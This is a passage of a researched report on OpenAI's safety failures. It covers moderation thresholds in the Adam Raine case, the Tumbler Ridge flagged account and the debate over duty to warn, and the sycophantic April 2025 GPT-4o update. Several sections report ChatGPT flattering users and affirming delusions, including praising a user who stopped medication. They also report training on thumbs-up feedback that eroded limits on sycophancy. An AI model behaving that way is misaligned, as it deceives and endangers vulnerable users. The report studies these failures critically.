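Suppose a company sends a message to a reviewer only if it scores above 90%. By the lawyers' figures, reviewers would have received 23 of Adam's messages and none of the other 354 that were flagged. If different reviewers had opened those 23 at different times, each might have seen only one sad message from a teenager who had already received a helpline number.

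A rule like this treats each flagged message separately, so it cannot detect that an account has gone from two flags a week to 20. That increase is better evidence than most of the individual scores, because a classifier might easily misclassify one message but is very unlikely to make 20 unrelated mistakes about the same person in the same week. It can, however, repeat one mistake 20 times, for instance if the user is writing a novel about a suicidal character.

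Lowering the threshold does not fix this. A company that reviewed every message scoring above 50% would have seen more of Adam's messages, but it would also have had to read every other user's messages that scored that high. The company would instead need to add up the evidence for each account over time, a method called a cumulative alarm.

Even then, it matters which measure the company uses. The lawyers say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. His flags therefore seem to have grown at about the same pace as his total use, so the share of his messages that the software flagged may hardly have changed. Counting flags per week would have revealed the trend, but a system that tracked the share could have missed it completely. Dividing by use usually makes sense for a whole product, but it can hide the danger to one person. A teenager who spends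 four hours a day talking to a chatbot about his despair is probably not safer for also talking to it about other things.

The photo that scored 0% shows the same weakness. A picture of an ordinary object in a bedroom may look harmless by itself, but its meaning may depend on what the person has written over several months.

Companies' safety tests can have this blind spot too. Edelson PC's lawyers point to two scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model scored 100% on refusing requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% on later tests that used longer conversations. The lawyers attribute the drop to the length of the conversations, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the later tests as deliberately challenging, so harder questions probably explain some of it.

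On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. By October 2025, it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5 that month, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The two findings may not conflict, since a model can reply acceptably to each message and still miss a harmful pattern across the conversation.

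### What OpenAI was looking for

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for people who broke the rules and not for users in distress. OpenAI's own publications and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting show what changed during the year:

| Kind of trouble | Early 2025 | Changes by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, influence operations, child exploitation | Investigators searched for them | None reported |
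| Suicide and self-harm | OpenAI tested models before release but did not search conversations | OpenAI searches conversations, and parents can get alerts |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | Not in the standard tests | OpenAI added them to the standard tests |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | OpenAI studied it with researchers at MIT | OpenAI added it to the standard tests |
| Sycophancy | OpenAI was still developing a test | OpenAI sped up the work after the April update |

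The family's lawyers say that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message Adam sent and scored it for self-harm. That claim and the lack of any search for self-harm in early 2025 could both be true, because software can score every message without anyone using the scores to look for people in trouble. In that case, the flags would have been of the last type listed earlier, which the software stores and nobody acts on.

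OpenAI had understandable reasons for its priorities. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, although it does not require them to search for it. People who run fraud or influence operations are breaking the rules, and a company can ban them. A lonely person who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night has broken no rule, and it is much less obvious what the company should do.

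OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because the company had already identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. But heavy use could still be a useful warning sign, and OpenAI already measured how often people came back to ChatGPT, because it regarded frequent use as a sign of success.

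### Classifiers that nobody had connected

For the study with MIT, OpenAI helped build and publicly released classifiers that detect emotional patterns in conversations. Adler ran them on Brooks's conversation, and they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming how special he was, Futurism reported. The percentages come from a single sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

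OpenAI had not said whether it used these classifiers on live conversations. If it did, nothing in Brooks's case suggests that it acted on the results, as Adler complained to Nolan.

Adler's percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for other users. ChatGPT was flattering a great many people in the spring of 2025. If, say, 70% of its messages to all users showed unwavering agreement, then a rate of 85% would not have made Brooks stand out, and the classifier would have been a poor way to find people in his situation.

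But a high score for everyone would itself have been a warning about ChatGPT, rather than about any particular user. This kind of problem is easier to detect, because a company needs only a random sample of replies to find out whether its chatbot agrees with people too much. With 10,000 replies, it could estimate the rate of unwavering agreement to within about one percentage point, assuming the classifier was accurate, and it could repeat the measurement after every update. Nobody would have to identify a user or decide whether to call the police. To find one person planning violence, the company has to screen all of its users. If one user in a million is planning violence, a random sample of 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including any such person.

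## How a flagged case is judged: the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's screening software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had spent several days describing gun violence. People at the company read her messages, argued about them and banned her, but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people. The software detected the warning and the review queue passed it on, but it went no further than the people who had to judge how serious it was.

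### From the flag to the apology

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do about the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some of them thought her messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI only closed the account.

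Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back did not catch her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) once it learned of the shooting. The public learned of the June flag from the Journal about ten days after the attack.

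Altman's apology to the town appeared on April 24, a month after he promised it to British Columbia's premier and the local mayor, according to the timeline in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

### "Credible and imminent"

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company would have gone to the police only if the account showed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The risk had to be both credible and imminent, and each requires different evidence.

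A risk is *credible* if there is good reason to think the person might carry out violence. Having a detailed plan, a real target, access to a weapon or a history of violence helps show this. Violent writing alone is much weaker evidence. Threat assessment specialists distinguish making a threat from posing one, because many people who make threats never intend to act on them and some attackers never threaten anyone.

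OpenAI's reviewers had to judge credibility from the messages, but the local police had more context. The Wall Street Journal reports that officers had gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. She had also made a video game that simulated a mass shooting and posted pictures of herself at a gun range. An officer who received the messages could have read them alongside the record of those visits, which OpenAI's staff could not do. It therefore seems wrong to require the messages to prove the danger by themselves before the company tells the police.

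*Imminent* means about to happen, and evidence from eight months before an act can rarely show that. Suppose reviewers believe that a user has a 10% chance of attacking someone within a year, which would be extremely alarming. If the attack is equally likely to come in any week of that year, the chance of one in the coming week is only about 0.2%. If the weekly risk were 10% and stayed there, an attack within the year would be more than 99% likely.

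The signs that an attack is close also tend to appear late. In 2018 the FBI published a study of 63 "active shooters" in the United States. Of those whose planning time the FBI could establish, 77% had planned for a week or longer. But only 46% had spent a week or longer on practical preparation, such as getting a weapon. In June 2025, Van Rootselaar may not yet have chosen a date, or even decided to attack.

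Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send officers to someone's house that night, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone outside the company should know. Unlike an hour, eight months is long enough to arrange treatment or keep guns out of a home.

The word "imminent" can also have a looser meaning. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a man who had told a psychiatrist, hired by his lawyer, about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill women. The court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose it, even though the law protects what people tell their lawyers more strictly than almost anything else. The judges required the danger to be imminent, but they explained that a clear and serious threat could be urgent even when the harm was some way off.

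OpenAI had legal reasons to favour the stricter meaning. The US Stored Communications Act limits when certain online services may disclose their users' messages. One exception applies when a service believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's privacy law has a similar exception. Neither law requires disclosure in an emergency, so a company that waits for an emergency before disclosing runs little risk of breaking either law.

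### Who made the decision

OpenAI accepts that it considered telling the police and chose not to. The lawsuits are partly about who made that choice and why.

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school filed suits on September 2, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on September 21.

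The families allege that OpenAI's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that the decision was made by Chris Lehane, the team's head, "or by someone in his chain of command", with Altman's approval (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia likewise alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. The province relies on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

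Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not Lehane, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not name the person who made the decision.

The Journal's sources support the claim that some employees wanted to call the police. The claim about Lehane has weaker support because the complaint makes it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. Internal emails or sworn testimony could confirm or refute the Lehane claim.

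The Journal's account and the families' also differ on an important point. The Journal describes a divided group in which "some employees" wanted to go to the police, while the families describe a team that had reached a recommendation. If the staff were divided, somebody had to decide, and a leader who sided with those more cautious about a referral made a judgement that other competent people shared. If the investigators had agreed on a referral, someone with less training in assessing threats may have overruled the people whose job it was to assess them.

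The messages should help show how strong the warning was. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In court, the company asked to keep the conversations sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act.

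On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. In more than a month, no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The judge ordered the release of court documents on December 8. She allowed narrow redactions, for example of practical guidance on weapons, and left the parties to negotiate over the complete logs.

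### The duty to warn

OpenAI first responded to the lawsuits in September by filing dozens of motions arguing that courts in British Columbia, rather than U.S. courts, should hear them. The motions argued that the shooting involved the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health services, and that the witnesses live there (quoted in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

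OpenAI's second answer is that it had no legal duty to call anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report of December 7, which says the company told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also denied having a duty to warn in its defence against a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

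The therapist's duty comes from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court did not require the violence to be imminent.

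OpenAI has a fair argument that this duty doesn't cover it. A therapist has years of training and examines a patient they have taken on, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read a stranger's messages. California's courts have also been reluctant to extend the duty to threats against nobody in particular. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, but not which child. The county released him, and he killed a boy within a day. The state's supreme court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood. Much may therefore depend on whether Van Rootselaar's messages pointed to the school or to anyone in it.

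Besides drawing a comparison with therapists, the families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, partly over what ChatGPT told her. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also says she disliked updates made in the autumn of 2025, wrote that she would use another company's model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

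These numbers are relevant to whether ChatGPT encouraged her. They help OpenAI less on whether it should have warned the police because each refusal, like the referrals in the Raine case, was also a sign that something might be wrong. Some of the refused requests may have been trivial, though, and automatic refusals do not mean that a person at OpenAI knew about them. Her reported move to another model also shows a limit of any safeguard inside one product, since a second company would have had to notice her independently.

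The rules discussed so far differ mainly in whether they require action and how they treat time:

| Rule | Does it require action? | Who must be at risk | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rule for therapists | Yes | An identifiable person | No time limit |
| *Smith v. Jones*, Canada | No, it permits disclosure | An identifiable person or group | "Imminent", which can include urgent threats of later harm |
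| OpenAI in June 2025 | Only as company policy | Other people | Imminent |
| OpenAI by February 2026 | Only as company policy | Other people, even if the user names no target | Possibly imminent, even if the user gives no timing |

### Reasons for a high bar

Privacy is the most familiar objection to telling the police more often. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the technology news site BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot conversations could harm privacy. He argued that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and said he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. The commentator Amber Mac replied that the comparison fails because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive (BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* gives both views).

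Mac is right that an email service, unlike ChatGPT, does not reply to its users. That difference is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's replies, but not obviously a reason to tell the police about the user. People may confide more in something that answers sympathetically, which makes disclosure more intrusive. But OpenAI's software had already scanned Van Rootselaar's messages and its staff had read them, so she had lost much of her privacy before anyone raised the question of telling the police. A referral causes a different loss of privacy, because the state then holds a named person's private writing. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, head of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

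Mistaken reports to the police can do serious damage. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the distress an unnecessary police visit may cause a person and their family. In 2022 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. Police visits can also be fatal. In 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellbeing check. He said she had come towards him with a knife.

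Users may also stop confiding. The best-known evidence on this comes from psychotherapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule at different times, and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with about 5% more homicides. He attributes this to patients keeping quiet about violent thoughts, or therapists avoiding such patients. The effect seems too large, given how few killers are in therapy, and states that adopted the rule may have differed in other ways. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a duty to report must save lives.

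That risk seems real for chatbots. Someone with violent thoughts who fears the police may turn to a model that nobody monitors, and will see none of the 500 suggestions to get help. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Police can review only a limited number of reports. In 2023, companies sent about 36 million reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house that collects them. A Stanford study of that system (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that investigators were overwhelmed and often could not tell which reports to investigate first, partly because companies left out useful information. Threats of violence would produce far fewer reports, but most flags for rare dangers are false, and a small rural police station cannot employ a team to sort them.

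### Evidence for a lower bar

Schools have long acted on weak evidence of violence. In 2013 Virginia became the first American state to require threat assessment teams in its public schools. A team usually includes an administrator, a counsellor and a police officer, and it can meet without anyone having to show that an attack is imminent. When a student makes a threat, the team talks to the student and to others who know them, works out whether the threat is serious, and arranges whatever help or protection seems necessary.

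The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2018) studied 1,865 of these cases. Students whose threats the teams had judged serious had about 12 times the odds of trying to carry them out as those whose threats they had judged not serious. So people with enough context can sort threats much better than chance. In an earlier trial, Cornell and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools to use this method or to wait. Students who made threats at schools using it had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show whether the method prevents shootings, which are very rare.

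These results support a low bar for referrals that lead first to a conversation with people who know the student, but not for referrals that send armed police who don't. Schools that rely on monitoring software have also had trouble with false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that a program in Lawrence, Kansas, had raised more than 1,200 alerts about students over ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues.

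A chatbot company cannot easily do what a school does, because it may not know a user's real name or town and has no counsellor on hand. In June 2025, OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police. Closing the account dealt with the rule violation but did nothing about the danger that some of them saw. It may even have made that danger harder to see, because the company lost track of the user.

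British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but nobody can know whether a call would have done so. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had once taken guns out of her home, and the shooting still happened. In the *Tarasoff* case, too, the police had the warning and released the man. A more modest claim is that a call would have given the police a new reason to look again at someone they had worried about before, and that following it up would have taken one more visit to a house they had already visited. In this case the lower bar for calling the police looks clearly better, though that judgement benefits from hindsight.

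### How the rules changed after the shooting

In her letter of February 26, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals "more flexible". They now cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence even if the user does not discuss its target, means and timing. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, the company would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

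OpenAI therefore loosened the imminence test but kept it. The letter also suggests that the lack of a target, means and timing counted against a referral in June, since OpenAI would have had little need to excuse their absence if reviewers had not been looking for them.

OpenAI has not said exactly when the new criteria took effect, and it did not answer when Global News asked, according to the outlet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. O'Leary says the work with outside experts took place "several months ago", which would put it before the attack. If the criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI had a rule that would have sent Van Rootselaar's case to the police while she was still alive, and a record of the case to apply it to. Nobody seems to have reviewed the case again under the new criteria. Reopening closed cases after a change of criteria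 takes staff time, but far less than rereading everything, because reviewers have already picked these cases out.

O'Leary's assurance about the banned account is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anyone revising the criteria after February 10 would have made sure they covered this case, and even an honest reviewer now reads the messages with hindsight. A fairer test would mix these messages with those from other banned accounts and give them all to reviewers who did not recognise the case.

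Canada's federal government responded at first by extracting promises. Its privacy law did not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, Global News noted in February, and Solomon said he would hear what OpenAI proposed before turning to legislation. After a call with Altman in early March, he announced that the company had agreed to:

- set up a direct point of contact with the RCMP;
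- direct users in distress to local support services;
- report on its new systems for finding high-risk and repeat offenders, which Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine;
- review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any that met them.

The institute later gained access to OpenAI's protocols, and British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest into the shooting. Eby called OpenAI's commitments "cold comfort" and asked for a national reporting threshold for every company, since he did not trust companies to set their own when they face no consequences for failing to meet it. The province's lawsuit also asks the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

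A common threshold would prevent a user from escaping notice by choosing the company with the laxest rule. But if the threshold were wrong, every company would make the same mistake, and nobody has published the figures needed to set it well. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but her letter does not give the number of referrals.

The review of old cases could show how many people OpenAI banned without a referral but would now report. When BetaKit asked about the review, OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm that the company would do it. If it has, OpenAI knows the number. A count of ten would suggest that the new rule does little harm to privacy and takes little police time, while a count of ten thousand would mean that the police were about to receive a great many names, nearly all belonging to people who would never have hurt anyone.

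## What companies gain and lose by acting early

OpenAI's decision about the account in British Columbia concerned one user. When a warning is about the chatbot itself, acting on it usually means changing the product for everyone, and people may then use it less.

### Who pays for acting and who pays for waiting

A company that tones down its chatbot sees the drawbacks immediately. Usage falls by the next morning, engineers put off other work, and announcing the change amounts to admitting that something was wrong. The harm the change prevents is uncertain, may be months away, and would mostly have fallen on users and the people around them. If the change works, nobody can identify the users who would otherwise have become delusional.

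OpenAI predicted that ChatGPT would bring in nearly $10 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Suppose that making ChatGPT less flattering would cut that revenue by 5%, or about $500 million a year, and that its flattery seriously harms 100 people a year, doing $10 million of damage in each case. The harm comes to $1 billion, so the change is worth making. But if only one victim in ten wins compensation, the company expects to pay $100 million and is about $400 million better off doing nothing. With these numbers, the company has a financial reason to make the change only if more than half of the victims win. All the figures except the revenue forecast are hypothetical.

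The calculation leaves out what a company gains by acting early, such as a better reputation, fewer investigations and users who trust the product enough to stay. These gains may be large, but they are hard to quantify, so people in a meeting probably give them less weight than a usage chart.

OpenAI had once acted on a similar warning, when it had less to lose. In 2020 its language model powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and some users became distressed when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees thought the arrangement was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. OpenAI had no chatbot of its own at the time, so it gave up a customer, not its main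 product.

### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial among colleagues who cared about impressive research and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Colleagues credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

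Altman and other leaders had received the puzzling emails the month before. Jason Kwon said the emails "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before. A series of updates earlier that year had increased use of ChatGPT and made it act more like a friend.

The next update went further, partly because of how OpenAI trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later wrote that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

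Engineers built many versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behavior. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. A member of the team said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

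The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI's May 2 review, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A manager can do little with a report that a model feels off, but a report that it flatters people describes something OpenAI's written principles told the model not to do. OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague, and the employees, who spoke months later, may have remembered it as clearer than it was.

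The testers' opinion was the main evidence against HH, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass. The company relied on the numbers and released HH to all users on Friday, April 25. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users disagreed. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday its teams met in an improvised war room to work out what had gone wrong. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

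OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that Altman had also called too sycophantic. GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. This choice is the clearest sign in the episode of a trade-off between reducing sycophancy and keeping other improvements.

### What the usage figures could not show

Users preferred HH in the test but hated it a few days later. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the old one in taste tests and then infuriated Coca-Cola's customers. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes her guess that a flattering answer wins a side-by-side comparison but becomes tiresome when every answer flatters. A longer test might have caught the problem.

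A longer test would not have caught delusions, because they push usage figures up. When asked what a person slowly going insane looks like to a corporation, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said, "It looks like an additional monthly user" (New York Times article excerpted by Longreads, 2025). Suppose an A/B test has 100,000 users who each send four messages a day on average. The new version draws 70 of them (0.07%, the share of users in whom OpenAI later saw possible signs of psychosis or mania) into delusions, and each of the 70 starts sending 100 messages a day. The test would record a 1.7% rise in messages, which would look like a small improvement.

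OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is surely right for most people. But the return rate also rises when somebody cannot stop using ChatGPT, so a company that relies on that rate needs other evidence to distinguish useful from compulsive use. In April 2025, OpenAI's other evidence came from a few people who had talked to the model and disliked what they found.

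In the review, OpenAI promised to give more weight to the views of such people. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some versions early and to explain known limitations when it released an update.

Four former US government technologists examined these promises that July in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases, and asked who had approved the April update and what scores it had needed. OpenAI had also not arranged for outsiders to check its fixes. The brief lists cuts to OpenAI's safety staff and testing time in the year before the update, though it gives no direct evidence that either caused the mistake.

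### Three days for flattery, five months for delusions

OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days after the full release. The people who had written to OpenAI's leaders in March waited about five months for a default model that was less likely to agree with them.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that companies find out about a decline in quality when customers leave or complain. The users who mocked HH complained in public, with screenshots, and could easily have switched to a rival. Many of the people developing delusions had no reason to complain or leave.

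OpenAI's safety work took all summer. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users, and several later came to him with stories about their own relatives and friends. On August 7, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which challenged delusional thinking. OpenAI said sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests.

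When OpenAI acted on the quiet warning, the loudest response was a demand to undo the change. Users said that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. X made a similar compromise the following January, when it limited Grok's image tool to paying users.

Those users had real reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025. More than 20,000 people later signed petitions over its removal. Withdrawing the model had a downside for users as well as for OpenAI, though nobody knows how many people it helped, or how many of them another model would have helped as well.

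In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote to staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again.

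The memo shows that OpenAI's leaders saw the safer model as a commercial problem within about ten weeks of releasing it, and that they gave the whole staff a numerical target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not mention a matching target for reducing harm. Still, it would be unfair to read the memo as a decision to undo the safety work. Another update, released the same month as the memo, improved how ChatGPT recognised people in distress, and a company can pursue growth and safety together.

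Altman said in a livestream in late October that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for now. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, 190 days after GPT-5 came out. The company said publicly that few people still used GPT-4o, but officials said in internal meetings that they had also found its potential for harm hard to contain, according to people who spoke to the Journal.

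By then, 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. The Journal put that at perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and Fortune (2026) at about 100,000. Retiring the model had become much easier than in August, which may be why OpenAI did it then. OpenAI may also have waited to give attached users time to adjust. The Human Line Project, a support group, says most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involve GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because GPT-4o was the default in the world's most popular chatbot for more than a year.

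### Was the quiet harm just harder to recognise?

OpenAI could reasonably reply that it took longer to respond to delusions because they were harder to see. Anyone could see HH's flattery in a single screenshot, but a delusion builds up over weeks of private conversation. OpenAI also said in its review that people had increasingly used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice over the past year, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

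Some of the people writing to OpenAI would have become ill even without ChatGPT. A review by the epidemiologist Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. At that rate, about 11,000 of them would develop such a disorder every month anyway, so receiving many strange emails could not show that the chatbot was making anyone ill.

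A chatbot that tells a person with delusions that the delusions are true is malfunctioning, whether or not it caused them. OpenAI could have seen this happening by reading a few transcripts, without needing to show that the chatbot caused the delusions.

The general problem of sycophancy was also well known. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item about the withdrawal, traces it to 2021, when the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra called models of this kind "sycophants". In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it.

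The strongest evidence comes from the weekend of the HH complaints. Some of the screenshots were funny, but others showed the harm that OpenAI was slow to address. Nolan describes a user who claimed to be "god" and a "prophet". ChatGPT congratulated the user on "stepping into something very big". Georgetown Law cites another user who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI acknowledged in its review that this kind of behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

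The difficulty of recognising the harm can explain the delay in March and April, but not the months of delay after May 2. By then OpenAI itself had described the danger, and Altman had said the fault predated HH.

A better defence for the later months is that the problem was harder to fix. OpenAI could replace HH with GG in a day, but a model that handled delusions well required new tests and new training. But some useful steps did not need a new model. In August, OpenAI started reminding users to take breaks during long sessions, which it could probably have done in May. It could also have gone back to a version older than GG. Nobody outside the company knows how much less sycophantic that version was, so the harm that going back would have prevented is hard to estimate.

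### Whether lawsuits speed up action

A lawsuit makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else, so the threat of one should make it act sooner. The timing in OpenAI's case only partly supports this. OpenAI released GPT-5, which brought the biggest single improvement, 19 days before the Raine family filed the first wrongful-death suit against the company. It took smaller steps soon after the suit, acknowledging the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations the same day and announcing parental controls a week later. Lawyers for the families also credit their suits with the retirement of GPT-4o.

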